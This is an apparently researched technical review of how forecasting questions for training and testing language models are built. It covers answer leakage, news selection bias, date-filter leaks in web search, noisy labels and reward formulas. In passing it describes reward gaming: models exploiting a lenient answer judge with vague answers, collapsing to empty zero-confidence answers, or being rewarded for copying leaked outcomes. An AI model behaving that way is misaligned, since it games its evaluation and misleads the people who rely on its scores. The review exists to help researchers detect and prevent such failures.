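Paleka and colleagues argue that yes/no questions written from articles lean towards things that happened, because of what newspapers choose to report. A newspaper will report that schools in Nevada are closing this week, but not that schools in Washington are staying open. Their examples come from Daily Oracle, the question set that Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024) introduced in *Are LLMs Prescient?*. Two of these questions, both of which resolved yes, ask whether a body will turn up in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024, and whether a recall of apple juice will grow to 133,500 cases by September 2024.

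Before the event, a sensible forecaster would have put the chance of a body on Omira Street close to zero. A forecaster who knows that the question comes from a news article should say yes, because nobody would make up such a detail, and would score much better without knowing anything more about Detroit. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of Daily Oracle questions have this flaw, though they admit the figure is subjective.

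Dai and colleagues tried to balance the answers by having a model write one question with the answer yes and one with the answer no for each article. The wording can still reveal the answer. One of their questions is whether the key prosecution witness in the New York hush money trial will be someone other than Michael Cohen. The answer is no, and people rarely phrase a question that way unless the witness is Cohen.

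The researchers also had a model score every question on seven criteria, each worth up to two points, and kept those that scored at least 13 out of 14. The criteria included having no leaked information and no obvious answer. On a sample of 60 questions, the filter's verdict matched the combined scores of four people 85% of the time. But because the model and the people judged one question at a time, they could not have found a pattern that only shows up across thousands of questions.

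Hindsight also affects questions that people wrote before the event, because researchers can only use those that have already been resolved. For example, if "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" appears in a set of questions resolved by January 2024, the answer must be yes, since a no could not be confirmed until 2036. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in a 2024 dataset by Danny Halawi and others had resolved early like this. Researchers can avoid this by keeping only questions that would have been resolved by now whatever the answer.

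### Guessing the answer without any news

To measure the extent of such patterns, Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model, DeBERTa, to answer the questions without any articles. The version they used dates from 2021, so its original training data could not have covered the events. For multiple-choice questions, it received the question and four options and picked a letter. For yes/no questions, the researchers balanced the answers so that always saying yes or always no would be right half the time. They trained the model on earlier questions and tested it on later ones.

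To make the results comparable, the last column below roughly converts each one into the share of questions the model would have to solve for certain if it guessed blindly on the rest.

| Question set | Chance | DeBERTa's accuracy | Equivalent share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily Oracle, four options | 25% | up to 80% | 73% |
| Same method with DeepSeek-v3 and better prompts, four options | 25% | 55% | 40% |
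| Manifold, yes/no | 50% | 59% | 18% |
| Metaculus, yes/no | 50% | 55% | 10% |

An accuracy of 55% is barely better than chance on Metaculus, but on the generated multiple-choice questions it is more than twice what guessing would achieve, even though the model had no information about the news. DeepSeek-v3 also generated OpenForesight, so a newer generating model and better prompts were not enough to solve the problem.

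Paleka and colleagues believe that DeBERTa picks up only easy shortcuts, but some of its success could come from ordinary knowledge, so it doesn't follow that 40% of the questions are worthless. One Daily Oracle question is about how much Apple's shares will have risen by the end of June 2024, and one of the options is 149.5%. Ruling that out takes some sense of how shares behave, which a forecaster should have. The wrong options are still part of the problem, since a model generated them after being given the right one. An implausible option makes a question easier for reasons unrelated to predicting the event.

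### What each remedy removes

#### Adding altered questions

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) had a model change one or two details of each question, such as the place or subject, while keeping the theme and deadline. One altered question was whether Iran would report a successful winter crop of wheat and pistachios by August 2024. A model with web access then looked up the outcomes. Many altered questions resolve the opposite way from the originals, so a forecaster can't score well by always answering yes.

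The questions remain just as oddly specific. A training set might pair a question about a body on Omira Street with an altered copy about the next street. Without inside knowledge, nobody could tell which was real, so the best forecast for each would be 50%, even though the true chance of either event was close to zero. A model trained on such pairs would learn to give bizarre events far too high a probability, despite the perfectly balanced answers.

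#### Asking for a free-text answer

An open-ended question still assumes that the event happens, although a model can't answer it by favouring yes or by ruling out badly written options. For example, "Who will become chief conductor by 12 March?" assumes that the orchestra appoints someone by then, when a real forecaster would have to consider that it might not. Chandak and colleagues found that training on open-ended questions alone did not improve the model's forecasts on yes/no questions from Metaculus, and this assumption may be one reason.

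Free-text questions can also be too narrow or too easy. When the researchers reviewed their test questions by hand, they rejected those that had several possible answers, were of purely local interest, or concerned established facts or plans not yet carried out. One of their examples is who stepped down as a company's chief executive in a given month, which only requires knowing who held the job. About half of the questions that had passed the automatic checks failed this review. Narrow local questions may be harmless in training, but the other faults are likely to be at least as common in the training questions, which a weaker model wrote and no one reviewed by hand.

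#### Writing questions only from earlier news

Writing the question before finding the answer, as Turtel and colleagues do, prevents answers leaking from the source article and removes most of the bias towards events that happened. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes EvoForesight, a system that collects news from 125 websites every day and writes questions about events due to be settled the next day. The outcome does not exist yet, so it cannot be in the writing model's weights either. However, every question covers only the next day.

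Questions written in advance have a different bias. Bosse and colleagues noticed that questions about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months almost always resolved no. Examples include deadlines for European Union policies and the ratification of a pay deal at Canada Post. A model could do well on these questions by always answering no. This is less of a problem than the Omira Street pattern, because large institutions really are slow and what the model learned would hold outside the question set. It would become a problem if the model applied the same rule to next week's deadlines or to decisions already on the agenda.

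#### What all three leave

None of these methods changes which events newspapers cover. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a company that closes in early 2025. Forecasters in 2024 could have asked many questions about its 2025 results, such as its third-quarter revenue, which turned out to be zero. But few articles mention the company after it closes, so a question writer working from 2025 news is unlikely to ask about it. Writing questions from 2024 news would help in this case, but would still miss events that no newspaper mentioned beforehand. A model trained on news questions is therefore trained on too few failures that got little coverage, and this gap can't be detected with a test set made from news.

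### Wrong and ambiguous answers

Some recorded answers will be wrong however carefully researchers filter the questions. The damage depends on whether the errors are random.

Rad and colleagues consider the simple case in which each response earns a reward of 1 or 0. They define J as the share of good responses that earn a 1 minus the share of bad responses that do. J is 1 when marking is perfect and 0 when it is random. If 5% of good responses miss the reward and 5% of bad ones receive it, J is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. In their analysis, training moves the language model towards good responses whenever J is above zero, and marking errors mainly slow it down. When J is below zero, training makes the language model worse. They saw the same reversal when they trained a small model to write Python programs with deliberately corrupted rewards.

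Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, ran a similar test on Qwen3-8B, the model OpenForecaster-8B was made from. Each time a programming problem came up, they inverted the test results for all the responses to it with a chosen probability. Inverting them 20% of the time lowered performance by less than one percentage point on average, though with so few runs the true loss could be almost three points. Performance fell by about two points at 30% and sharply at 40%.

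Training can still work despite these errors because they weaken the average training signal without reversing it, provided they are rare enough. Let A be the difference between a response's reward and its group's average, divided by the spread of rewards in the group. Inverting every reward turns A into −A. If this happens with probability p, the average signal is (1 − p)A − pA = (1 − 2p)A. An error rate of 5% therefore leaves 90% of the signal, and a rate of 20% leaves 60%. The signal keeps the correct sign as long as p is below one half.

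A wrong answer to a yes/no forecasting question also affects every response to that question. But a wrong answer in a dataset stays wrong each time the question is used, whereas Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up. Chandak and colleagues went through their training set five times, so their model was trained on the same mistakes five times.

The other difference is that a forecaster also has to state a probability, and random errors in the recorded answers change which probability scores best. A proper score is highest on average when the model states the probability of the recorded answer. If 5% of yes/no answers are inverted at random, an event with a true chance of 90% is recorded as yes 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 86% of the time, so training pulls the model towards 86%. When the recorded answer to an open-ended question is wrong, hardly any response will match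 it, so the response with the lowest probability scores best. This makes the model slightly less confident in general but doesn't push it towards a particular wrong answer.

The choice of score also affects how much a mislabelled question counts. In 2024 Paleka and colleagues used the Brier score instead of the log score because they expected some of the answers in their data to be wrong. Turtel and colleagues train with the log score and limit forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%. A forecast of 99.9% on a mislabelled question scores −6.9, about the same as the total for 19 correct forecasts of 70%.

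An ambiguous question can cause grading errors in some responses but not others. If three companies invested in a start-up in July and the dataset records only one, a response that names either of the others counts as wrong. Such errors seem to be worse than errors that affect every response to a question. With 10% errors, Plesner and colleagues got a best score of 0.891 when they inverted the grades of whole groups of responses and 0.864 when they inverted those of single responses, compared with 0.900 for training without errors. They ran the single-response version only twice, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

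Systematic errors, such as those of a resolver that treats a lack of news as a no, are more dangerous because they don't cancel out. Suppose some obscure kind of event happens 30% of the time, and the resolver misses one in five of the events that happen. It will record 24% as yes, and the model will learn to predict 24%. More data will only bring its predictions closer to that wrong figure. If the same resolver also settles the test questions, the model will look perfectly calibrated. This is why the Metaculus questions in the study by Turtel and colleagues are a more convincing test than their generated questions, which share a resolver with the training data.

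Discarding doubtful questions reduces errors but narrows the selection. In 2024, Paleka and colleagues discarded 2,095 of 4,762 questions (44%) because their web model either could not settle them or contradicted the source article. In their tests, fewer than 5% of the answers were wrong. The remaining questions are likely to be about events that many websites covered, so the filtering may strengthen the bias towards prominent news.

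## What the model may read

Temporal leakage occurs when information from after the forecast date reaches the model through its weights or the articles it reads. If that information reveals the outcome, even a well-written question is no use for forecasting. Leakage inflates the model's test scores, and in training it rewards the model for recalling or copying outcomes, just as answer leakage in a question's wording does.

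### How later information gets in

A model trained on text from after the forecast date may recall the outcome instead of predicting it. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) found that instructing a model to ignore such information is a poor substitute for using a model that was never trained on it.

Training on forecasting questions also teaches the model their outcomes, which can give away the answers to other training questions. Paleka and colleagues describe a model that learns from one question who won an election and is then asked who will win the earlier primaries. Training in date order would prevent this. Chandak and colleagues tried both date order and random order and saw no notable difference, so the effect is probably small for OpenForesight.

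Web search is harder to control. Researchers usually rely on the search engine's date filter to keep out pages from after the forecast date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, found several ways past it:

- A missile database first published in 2017 passed a filter set to November 2021, although it now listed launches up to 2023.
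- A 2016 article had nothing new in its text, but a box of related stories mentioned a North Korean missile launch in December 2023, which settled the question.
- A page marked as last updated in 2020 mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
- A timeline of relations between the US and Iran ran to 2025 and listed no war, so a model could infer that none had broken out by 2024.

Even if every page is dated correctly, today's search engine chooses which ones to show. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, and the Wuhan Institute of Virology featured prominently, although it became world-famous only with the pandemic. A model could infer from the selection alone that the institute would become important.

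Late reporting can expose the answer to a question made from news. Suppose a chief executive resigns on 3 March and a magazine first mentions it on 20 April. A question written from the magazine article may get 20 April as its resolution date. A model allowed to read everything up to a month before that date can read the March reports of the resignation.

### How much leakage inflates scores

El Lahib and colleagues took 393 resolved questions from Metaculus and retrieved about 100 pages for each through Google, with the date filter set to the day the question opened. They did the same with DuckDuckGo for 389 of the questions. A language model, gpt-oss-120b from OpenAI, then rated how much each page revealed. About a third of the pages contained something from after the cutoff. For 71% of the questions, at least one page from Google gave a strong hint or more, and for 41%, at least one stated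 the answer. The figures for DuckDuckGo were 81% and 55%. The leaks were worse for older questions, presumably because website owners had more time to update the pages.

The researchers measured the effect on forecasts using 93 yes/no questions from 2025 for which Google had returned a page with the answer. gpt-oss-120b had a Brier score of 0.242 when it read only clean pages, close to the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. The score fell to 0.108 when it read the pages with strong hints or the answer itself. Bosse and colleagues found a gap of only 0.045 between Gemini 2.5 Flash and the much stronger Gemini 3 Pro on their own questions, so leakage on this scale could easily reverse a ranking of models. The average effect over all questions would be smaller, since the researchers picked those with the worst leaks.

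Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, looked for leakage in the model's reasoning instead. They split each written explanation into individual claims and checked when each one first became public. They measured a claim's influence by having the model forecast with different subsets of the claims and averaging the change that the claim made to the forecast. Leakage is the share of the total influence that comes from claims that became public after the forecast date. If three claims have influences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the second became public after that date, the leakage is 30%.

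They tested three models on 1,942 older questions, whose outcomes the models could have memorised, and 827 newer ones that resolved after every model's knowledge cutoff.

| Questions | Method | Qwen3.5-35B | Kimi K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | Instruction to respect the date | 5.2% | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| Older | Date-filtered search | 13.1% | 8.9% | 4.7% |
| Older | Search, with every claim checked | 1.8% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
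| Newer | Instruction to respect the date | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Newer | Date-filtered search | 16.7% | 17.0% | 18.5% |
| Newer | Search, with every claim checked | 3.7% | 2.7% | 4.2% |

On the newer questions the models had nothing to remember, so almost all the leakage in the search condition must have come from the pages. In Zhang and colleagues' remedy, the third method in the table, a checking program removes any claim that is too recent, the model searches again, and the final forecast may use only the question and the claims that passed. On the older questions, this cut the leakage from search by 83% to 89% and raised the Brier score by at most 0.015. But the program can check only what the model writes down. The model that makes the final forecast has the same weights, so a remembered outcome could affect its probability without appearing in any claim.

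### Correcting a score for what the model remembers

Researchers often look for memorised outcomes by comparing a model's scores on questions from before and after its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this comparison is misleading. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none of them could have memorised an outcome. Four still did significantly better on the earlier half of the questions, by up to 0.061 on the Brier score. A model knows more about the period just before its cutoff, and as this knowledge gradually goes out of date, its scores decline in a way that looks just like leakage.

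Separating leakage from the effect of stale knowledge requires an outside reference, and Zhang and Stadie propose two. The first is the cutoff date. Knowledge goes stale gradually, while memory of outcomes should stop abruptly at the cutoff, so a sudden jump in error there suggests leakage. The second is a control model that can't have seen any of the outcomes but whose knowledge ages in the same way. If the tested model's Brier score gets worse by 0.05 from the earlier questions to the later ones, and the control's by 0.03, the remaining 0.02 is the estimate of leakage. Adding it to a measured score of 0.15 gives a corrected score of 0.17.

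They also work out why a vague memory does so much damage. Let h be the honest forecast, y the outcome (1 or 0) and w the share of the distance from h to y that the leaked information moves the forecast. The new forecast is (1 − w)h + wy, and its error is (1 − w)(h − y). Squaring this gives the new Brier score, which is lower than the honest one by

(h − y)² × w(2 − w).

If a model without leaked information forecasts 40% and the event happens, its Brier score is 0.36. If a memory of the outcome moves the forecast halfway to 100%, to 70%, the score falls to 0.09, which is three quarters of the way to a perfect score of 0. Under this formula, leakage also matters most on surprising outcomes, where the error without leakage is large.

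Zhang and Stadie tested their methods by training two copies of a Qwen3.5 model on the same documents, with the outcomes removed for one copy. The copy that saw the outcomes improved its Brier score by about 0.01 with one document about a question and by 0.063 with 64. The methods detected the planted leakage at the right date and found none in the clean copy.

They found clear leakage in one commercial model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Its error jumped by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff (95% interval: 0.057 to 0.124), relative to forecasts that older GPT-5 models had made in real time. The estimate uses only 60 questions on one side of the cutoff and 339 on the other. They found no significant leakage in other leading models, but most of those tests could only have detected an effect of about 0.05 or more. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were only 0.015 apart in the study by Bosse and colleagues, so leakage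 too small for most of these tests to detect could still change a model's ranking.

### OpenForesight's safeguards

Chandak and colleagues give their model articles from CCNews, the archive they also used to create the questions, instead of search engine results. The archive's monthly snapshots preserve each article as it was when Common Crawl downloaded it, so they don't include later edits.

For each question, the model may read only articles published at least one month before the resolution date. This gap helps keep the answer from leaking when an article's date is slightly wrong or when newspapers reported the event up to a month late. It also excludes some legitimate evidence. President Zelensky proposed Yulia Svyrydenko as prime minister on 14 July 2025, three days before parliament voted. A human forecaster could have used that news on the eve of the vote, but the model could read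 nothing published after mid-June.

As a further check on the test questions, the search model grok-4.1-fast looked for the earliest date on which each answer was known, and the researchers dropped questions whose answers predated the test period. This removed at least a quarter of the questions checked, so late reporting is common. The training questions never had this check, and the one-month margin does not help when an article appears two months after the event. Some training questions must therefore come with passages that contain the answer. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that late reporting makes some questions easier, but argue that it should not affect comparisons between models. That is reasonable for a test in which every model reads the same passages. In training, however, the model still learns from those questions that copying the answer from a passage earns reward.

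Search ranking remains a smaller concern. The program that picks the passages is a language model from 2025, so what it learned about later events could influence which older articles it chooses. Paleka and colleagues suggest using older models or plain word matching instead, with some loss of quality.

Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) use a different frozen archive in *Hindcast*, replaying Polymarket questions against a fixed copy of public Reddit posts. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) objects that frozen archives deprive a forecasting program of the live web and restrict the tools it can use. The objection is fair, but the audit by El Lahib and colleagues makes it hard to justify an ordinary date filter as the alternative.

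### What Qwen3 may already know

The weakest point is that Qwen3's own training text may include the outcomes of OpenForesight's training questions, which resolve between January 2024 and April 2025. Qwen3 has no official cutoff. If its training text ends in June 2024, one of the two cutoff dates the model outputs most often, it may cover nearly half a year of those outcomes. If it ends closer to the model's release in April 2025, it may cover most of them.

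Chandak and colleagues reply that Qwen3 usually treats questions about 2024 as questions about the future. This is weak evidence, because a model's answers can say it has no knowledge of an event that was in its training data, as may have happened with GPT-4o and the meeting between Biden and Xi. Comparing the untrained model's accuracy on early and late training questions would not settle this either, for the reason Zhang and Stadie give.

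The results for other models are stronger evidence. The same training also improved Llama 3.1, which Meta says has a cutoff of December 2023. If that date is right, all the training questions are about later events. The test questions for OpenForecaster-8B also all date from after Qwen3's release, so memorised training outcomes can't directly raise its test score. Memorisation is more likely to have lowered the score, by wasting training questions or by teaching the model to be as confident in its forecasts as in outcomes it remembers.

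Training only on events after the model's release removes the doubt. In *AlphaBet*, published in October 2026, researchers at Georgia Tech and Amazon trained GLM-4.5-Air, released on 28 July 2025, on questions with forecast dates from 1 August 2025 to the end of February 2026. The drawback is the wait for enough events, but OpenForesight has about 52,000 questions from 16 months of events, or more than 3,000 a month. For questions made from news, a clean training set therefore means waiting some months and using a model that is no longer the newest.

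### Choosing passages

The system behind OpenForecaster-8B searches about a million articles from 60 news sources. It splits them into passages of 512 tokens (words or parts of words), or several paragraphs each. An embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, turns each passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages about similar things get similar lists. The system does the same with the question, finds the passages whose lists are closest to the question's, and gives the forecasting model those passages along with the question.

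Chandak and colleagues tested this on their validation questions with models of different families and sizes. Five passages raised accuracy by 9 to 18 percentage points. More than five brought little further improvement, so they used five in all later tests. In training, they gave the model a random number of passages, from none to five, so that it would learn to work with different amounts of evidence.

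The gain is large considering that the newest passage is at least a month old. It contrasts with the result of El Lahib and colleagues, whose model did no better with clean pages (0.242) than with none (0.244). The questions probably explain the difference. An article about a government in trouble may name the likely successors, which helps a lot when the answer is a name but less when a yes/no question already names the event. El Lahib and colleagues also supplied an average of 73 clean sources per question, which may have buried the useful ones, and their questions were an unusual selection.

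### Prepared research and forecasting tools

Better reading material may also help a model learn more from training. The forecasting company Mantic tested this in *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a March 2026 guest post for the AI company Thinking Machines. Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 generated yes/no questions. Before training, research agents investigated each question and wrote up their findings for the model to read.

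The model also had tools for building a forecast out of scenarios. For a question about whether two countries will sign a peace treaty by June, it might give a 30% chance that talks are going well, and an 80% chance of a signing by June if they are. If it gives the remaining 70% to stalled talks, with a 5% chance of a signing, the forecast is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 27.5%. In practice, the model described when the event might happen in each scenario, and the tools calculated the probability for the deadline.

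Mantic measured the results with a rescaled log score, on which answering 50% every time scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100.

| Setup | Gain from training | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| With prepared research and tools | 7 points | 45.8 (from 38.6) |
| Question only | 3 points | below 38.6 |

The rise from 38.6 to 45.8 is equivalent to raising the typical probability given to the true outcome from about 65% to 69%. Without research and tools, the model never reached the fully equipped model's starting score. Mantic concludes that research and tools give the model a better start and help it learn. This makes sense, because a model with no evidence can learn little beyond general caution and base rates. But Mantic added the research and the tools together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

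The dates in this study also call for some caution. The training questions run from August 2024 to December 2025, after the model's stated cutoff, but OpenAI didn't release the model until August 2025. The test questions come from a Metaculus tournament in the second quarter of 2025, so some of the training questions are about later events. No test question appeared in training, but a model can still learn something about an earlier event from the outcome of a later one, as in Paleka and colleagues' example of the election and the primaries. Since both versions of the model would benefit, the comparison between them is more reliable than either gain on its own.

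### An archive the model can search

In both of these designs, someone else chooses what the model reads. Training a model to do its own research requires an archive that it can search repeatedly as it stood on a given day. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds one from 18.8 million CCNews articles dated March 2025 to May 2026. It pairs the archive with 1,568 resolved Polymarket events, 1,338 for training and 230 (all from March 2026 or later) for testing.

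The model forecasts each event on about √n dates, where n is the number of days the event was open, with a minimum of three dates and a maximum of ten. An event open for 49 days gets seven. The last date is at least two days before the event closes. On each date, the model can search the articles available by then, read them in full and run calculations before giving a probability for every listed outcome.

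Access to these tools improved the Brier scores of all 12 models the researchers tested. With tools, the average score also improved from 0.670 in the first third of an event's life to 0.606 in the last third. Without tools, it stayed flat, as it should if the models had no new information and no memory of the outcome. These scores use Brier's original scale. The best model scored 0.546, which was worse than the market prices' score of 0.498. The market's real lead is probably larger, because the researchers had removed events for which market prices made the correct outcome almost certain.

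Forecast-Dojo dates an article by the publication or modification date in its metadata, or by the date of Common Crawl's visit if that is missing. If a newspaper publishes a story on 1 March, adds the outcome on 8 March without recording the change, and Common Crawl saves the page on 10 March, the model could read the outcome a week early. The researchers screen the events for articles that reveal the outcome, which should catch the worst cases. Any such articles that remain do more harm in training than in testing, because a model that runs its own searches scores best when it finds them.

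### Training the model to search

The AlphaBet researchers used this archive to train GLM-4.5-Air to search, read and forecast. They reward each forecast based on its Brier score, so one event's outcome provides feedback on several forecasts and the research behind them.

A forecaster's avoidable error has two parts. Let q be the best possible forecast from everything in the archive up to the forecast date, r the best forecast from what the model read, and p the forecast the model gave. The information gap is the expected loss from forecasting r instead of q, and the reporting gap is the expected loss from forecasting p instead of r. Under the Brier score, each gap is the squared difference between its two forecasts, summed over the outcomes and averaged over many cases.

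Suppose the articles a model reads justify a forecast of 60% on a yes/no event. In half of such cases the full archive would justify 80%, and in the other half 40%. The model forecasts 90%. On the original Brier scale, which counts each squared error twice, the information gap is 2 × 0.2² = 0.08 and the reporting gap is 2 × 0.3² = 0.18. On average, the model scores 0.26 worse than a perfect forecaster who had read the full archive. Better searching would reduce the information gap. A model that only receives prepared passages, like OpenForecaster-8B, can learn to reduce only the reporting gap, through better judgement.

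To find out which gap had shrunk, the researchers saved the articles that GLM-4.5-Air found before training and those it found after. They then gave each collection to four models, which had to forecast without searching.

| Model reading the articles | No articles | Articles found before training | Articles found after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.725 | 0.623 | 0.612 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.763 | 0.649 | 0.638 |
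| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.801 | 0.702 | 0.686 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, trained | 0.765 | 0.642 | 0.628 |

All four models scored slightly better, by 0.011 to 0.016, with the articles found after training than with those found before. Since this includes two models from other companies, the trained model's articles must be more useful in general, not just better suited to that model. But the improvement in judgement was about four times as large. Given the same articles, the trained model beat its untrained version by about 0.06. More than half of that advantage, 0.035, remained without articles, so much of the model's learning was about setting sensible probabilities whatever the evidence.

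This supports the simpler approach behind OpenForecaster-8B, since most of the measured gain came from a skill that a model can also learn from prepared passages. However, the experiment may understate the value of practising research. The untrained model scored 0.731 when it did its own searching but 0.702 when it received the articles it had found, while the trained model scored about the same either way. Training seems to have taught the model to search without making its forecasts worse.

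### Several dates for each event

The researchers also trained a version on the same 1,028 events with only one forecast date per event, split evenly among early, middle and late dates. The full version had 3,965 combinations of event and date. Both versions used the same amount of computation per training step. On the Forecast-Dojo test events, the one-date version scored 0.668 with 47.2% accuracy, and the full version scored 0.626 with 50.5% accuracy.

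The benefit was largest, at 0.072, for forecasts made more than two weeks before the event closed, and was only 0.017 for those made in the last three days. On a separate set of questions from FutureX, a benchmark of future events, the Brier score improved by only 0.012, which could easily be chance.

The improvement may not come from revisiting the same event. The version with several dates also had almost four times as many different training examples, and the researchers did not compare it with one trained on 3,965 different events. Carrying notes from one date to the next in a notebook did not help, and the version that did this scored 0.630. If the benefit comes from having more examples, the method is valuable mainly where questions are scarce, as they are on Polymarket. For OpenForesight, researchers could instead add more questions at four cents each.

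All of AlphaBet's training events come from Polymarket, where people wrote the questions before the event and listed the possible outcomes. A question written from a news article after the event is harder to ask as of several dates, because its background section describes the situation at one time. To ask about Ukraine's next prime minister as of May 2025, someone would have to remove the mention of July's scheduled vote, and few people would have thought to ask in May.

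## Scoring a free-text answer and its probability

OpenForecaster-8B ends each response with a short answer and an estimate of the probability that the answer is right. The training program computes the reward by judging whether the answer is correct, then using a formula to combine that result with the probability.

### Judging the answer

For the question about Ukraine's prime minister, "Svyrydenko" and "Yulia Svyrydenko" should both count as right. In answer matching, a second model decides whether an answer is right, which is much easier than forecasting because this model already has the correct answer.

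Chandak and colleagues use different judges for training and testing. The training judge is Qwen3-4B, a small relative of the model they train, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. They instruct it to match strictly but accept differences in capitalisation and common aliases. Using a small judge saves a lot of computation, because five passes through 52,000 questions with eight responses each produce about two million answers. The test judge is Llama-4-Scout, a larger model from Meta. In an earlier study, the same researchers found that Llama-4-Scout agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other, and that Qwen3-4B does well for its size.

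Testing uses a different judge from training because a model trained against one judge may learn to exploit that judge's weaknesses. Suppose the training judge is lenient and accepts "a member of the current government" as a match for Svyrydenko, who was a minister at the time. This answer covers dozens of people, so it would be marked correct far more often than any single name, and the model could justifiably give it a probability of 90%. Training would then make vague answers more common without teaching the model anything about Ukrainian politics. A stricter judge in testing would reject these answers, but a judge with the same weakness would accept them, and accuracy would appear to rise.

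Random leniency does less harm because, like random errors in the recorded answers, it only shifts the probabilities that the model learns to state.

The two judges agree on about 97% of responses, and manual checks found their verdicts accurate in at least 95% of cases. These figures are less impressive when most answers are wrong. Before training, Qwen3-8B gets about 19% of the validation questions right, so a judge that rejected every answer would agree with a perfect judge about 81% of the time. If the 97% was measured on similar responses, then in every hundred responses about 19 are right and the judges disagree on three. That is still good enough for comparing models scored by the same judge, but a difference of one or two percentage points in accuracy between two papers could be due entirely to their using different judges.

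### Deriving the free-form Brier score

The multi-class Brier score sums the squared errors over every possible outcome. An open-ended question has no list of outcomes, so Chandak and colleagues assume the forecaster gives probability q to its one answer and zero to everything else.

If the answer is right, the only error is the missing probability, and the score is (1 − q)². If it is wrong, there are two errors: q² for the probability on the wrong answer, and 1 for the true answer, which got no probability at all. The total is 1 + q². Reversing the signs so that higher is better, and then adding 1 to both, gives the free-form Brier score:

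- 1 − (q − 1)² if the answer is right
- −q² if the answer is wrong

An answer given a probability of 90% scores 0.99 if right and −0.81 if wrong. An answer given 0% scores 0 either way, so declining to forecast scores 0.

To see what this rewards, let p be the forecaster's real belief that its answer is right. The expected score is

p(2q − q²) − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

The last form shows that the expected score is highest when q = p, where it equals p². A forecaster that believes 30% has an expected score of 0.09 if it reports 30%, zero if it reports 60%, and less than zero if it reports more than 60%. Since p² rises with p, the forecaster does best by giving the answer it considers most likely and reporting the probability it believes.

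The formula also helps in interpreting average scores. A model that is right on 20% of questions scores 0.04 if it assigns every answer a probability of 20%, and −0.6 if it assigns every answer 100%. It would score 0.2 if it assigned 100% to its right answers and 0% to the rest. The untrained Qwen3-8B scores −0.009 on the validation set, slightly worse than if it had declined to forecast.

### The point for being right

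Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had already used the same formula as a training reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, where they trained models to answer questions and state their confidence. They gave one point for a correct answer and subtracted the squared error of the stated confidence q. The reward is therefore 1 − (q − 1)² for a correct answer and −q² for a wrong one. They use "Brier score" only for the squared error.

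The point for a correct answer is essential because, without it, a model that chooses its own answer can get a perfect score by giving one that is certain to be wrong and assigning it a probability of 0%. Damani and colleagues took a model they had already trained for accuracy and trained it further with the squared error as its only reward. Its accuracy fell to zero, and it gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence.

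*WorldReasoner* (2026), a test of forecasting agents, scores the agent's chosen option on multiple-choice questions by the squared error alone. An agent that gives its choices 50% and is right half the time averages 0.25. An agent that gives its choices 30% and is right 30% of the time averages 0.21, which counts as better because lower scores are better. The test also reports accuracy, so readers can spot the problem, but the score would be a poor training reward.

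A reward for answering or abstaining offers a practical way to understand the free-form Brier score. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) trains models to answer only when their chance of being right exceeds a threshold t that the user sets. One version of the reward gives 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, so answering has a positive expected reward only if the chance of being right is above t.

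If many users have thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 100%, an answer with confidence q is useful to those whose threshold is below q. Averaged over all users, the reward is q − q²/2 if the answer is right and −q²/2 if it is wrong, which is half the free-form Brier score. At 5% confidence, only one user in twenty would want the answer, so the score is nearly the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

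### Hard questions and the answer "Unknown"

This is a problem for training, because many forecasting questions have no likely answer. If the model's best guess has a 5% chance of being right, giving that guess with a stated probability of 5% scores 0.05² = 0.0025 on average, while answering "Unknown" with a probability of zero scores 0. The difference may be too small for the model to learn from.

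"Unknown" is the better choice for a model that is still overconfident. If the model assigns 15% to an answer whose true chance of being correct is 5%, its expected score is −0.0075. A model may therefore learn to stop guessing before it learns to state sensible probabilities. It then gets little practice on hard questions.

Chandak and colleagues solve this by adding another point for a correct answer, so the reward is accuracy plus the free-form Brier score. The honest 5% guess now scores 0.05 + 0.0025 = 0.0525 on average, 21 times as much as before, and even the overconfident version scores 0.0425. The best report stays the same because the extra point does not depend on the stated probability, and its expected value is highest for the most likely answer. In terms of the imagined users, the extra point gives more weight to those who want a best guess even when it is doubtful.

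They trained on the full OpenForesight set with three different rewards and compared the results on the validation questions:

| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy only | Negative free-form Brier score, worse than giving every answer 0% |
| Free-form Brier score only | Good Brier score, smaller gain in accuracy, "Unknown" in about 40% of samples |
| Accuracy plus free-form Brier score | Highest accuracy, equally good Brier score, "Unknown" in about 4% of samples |

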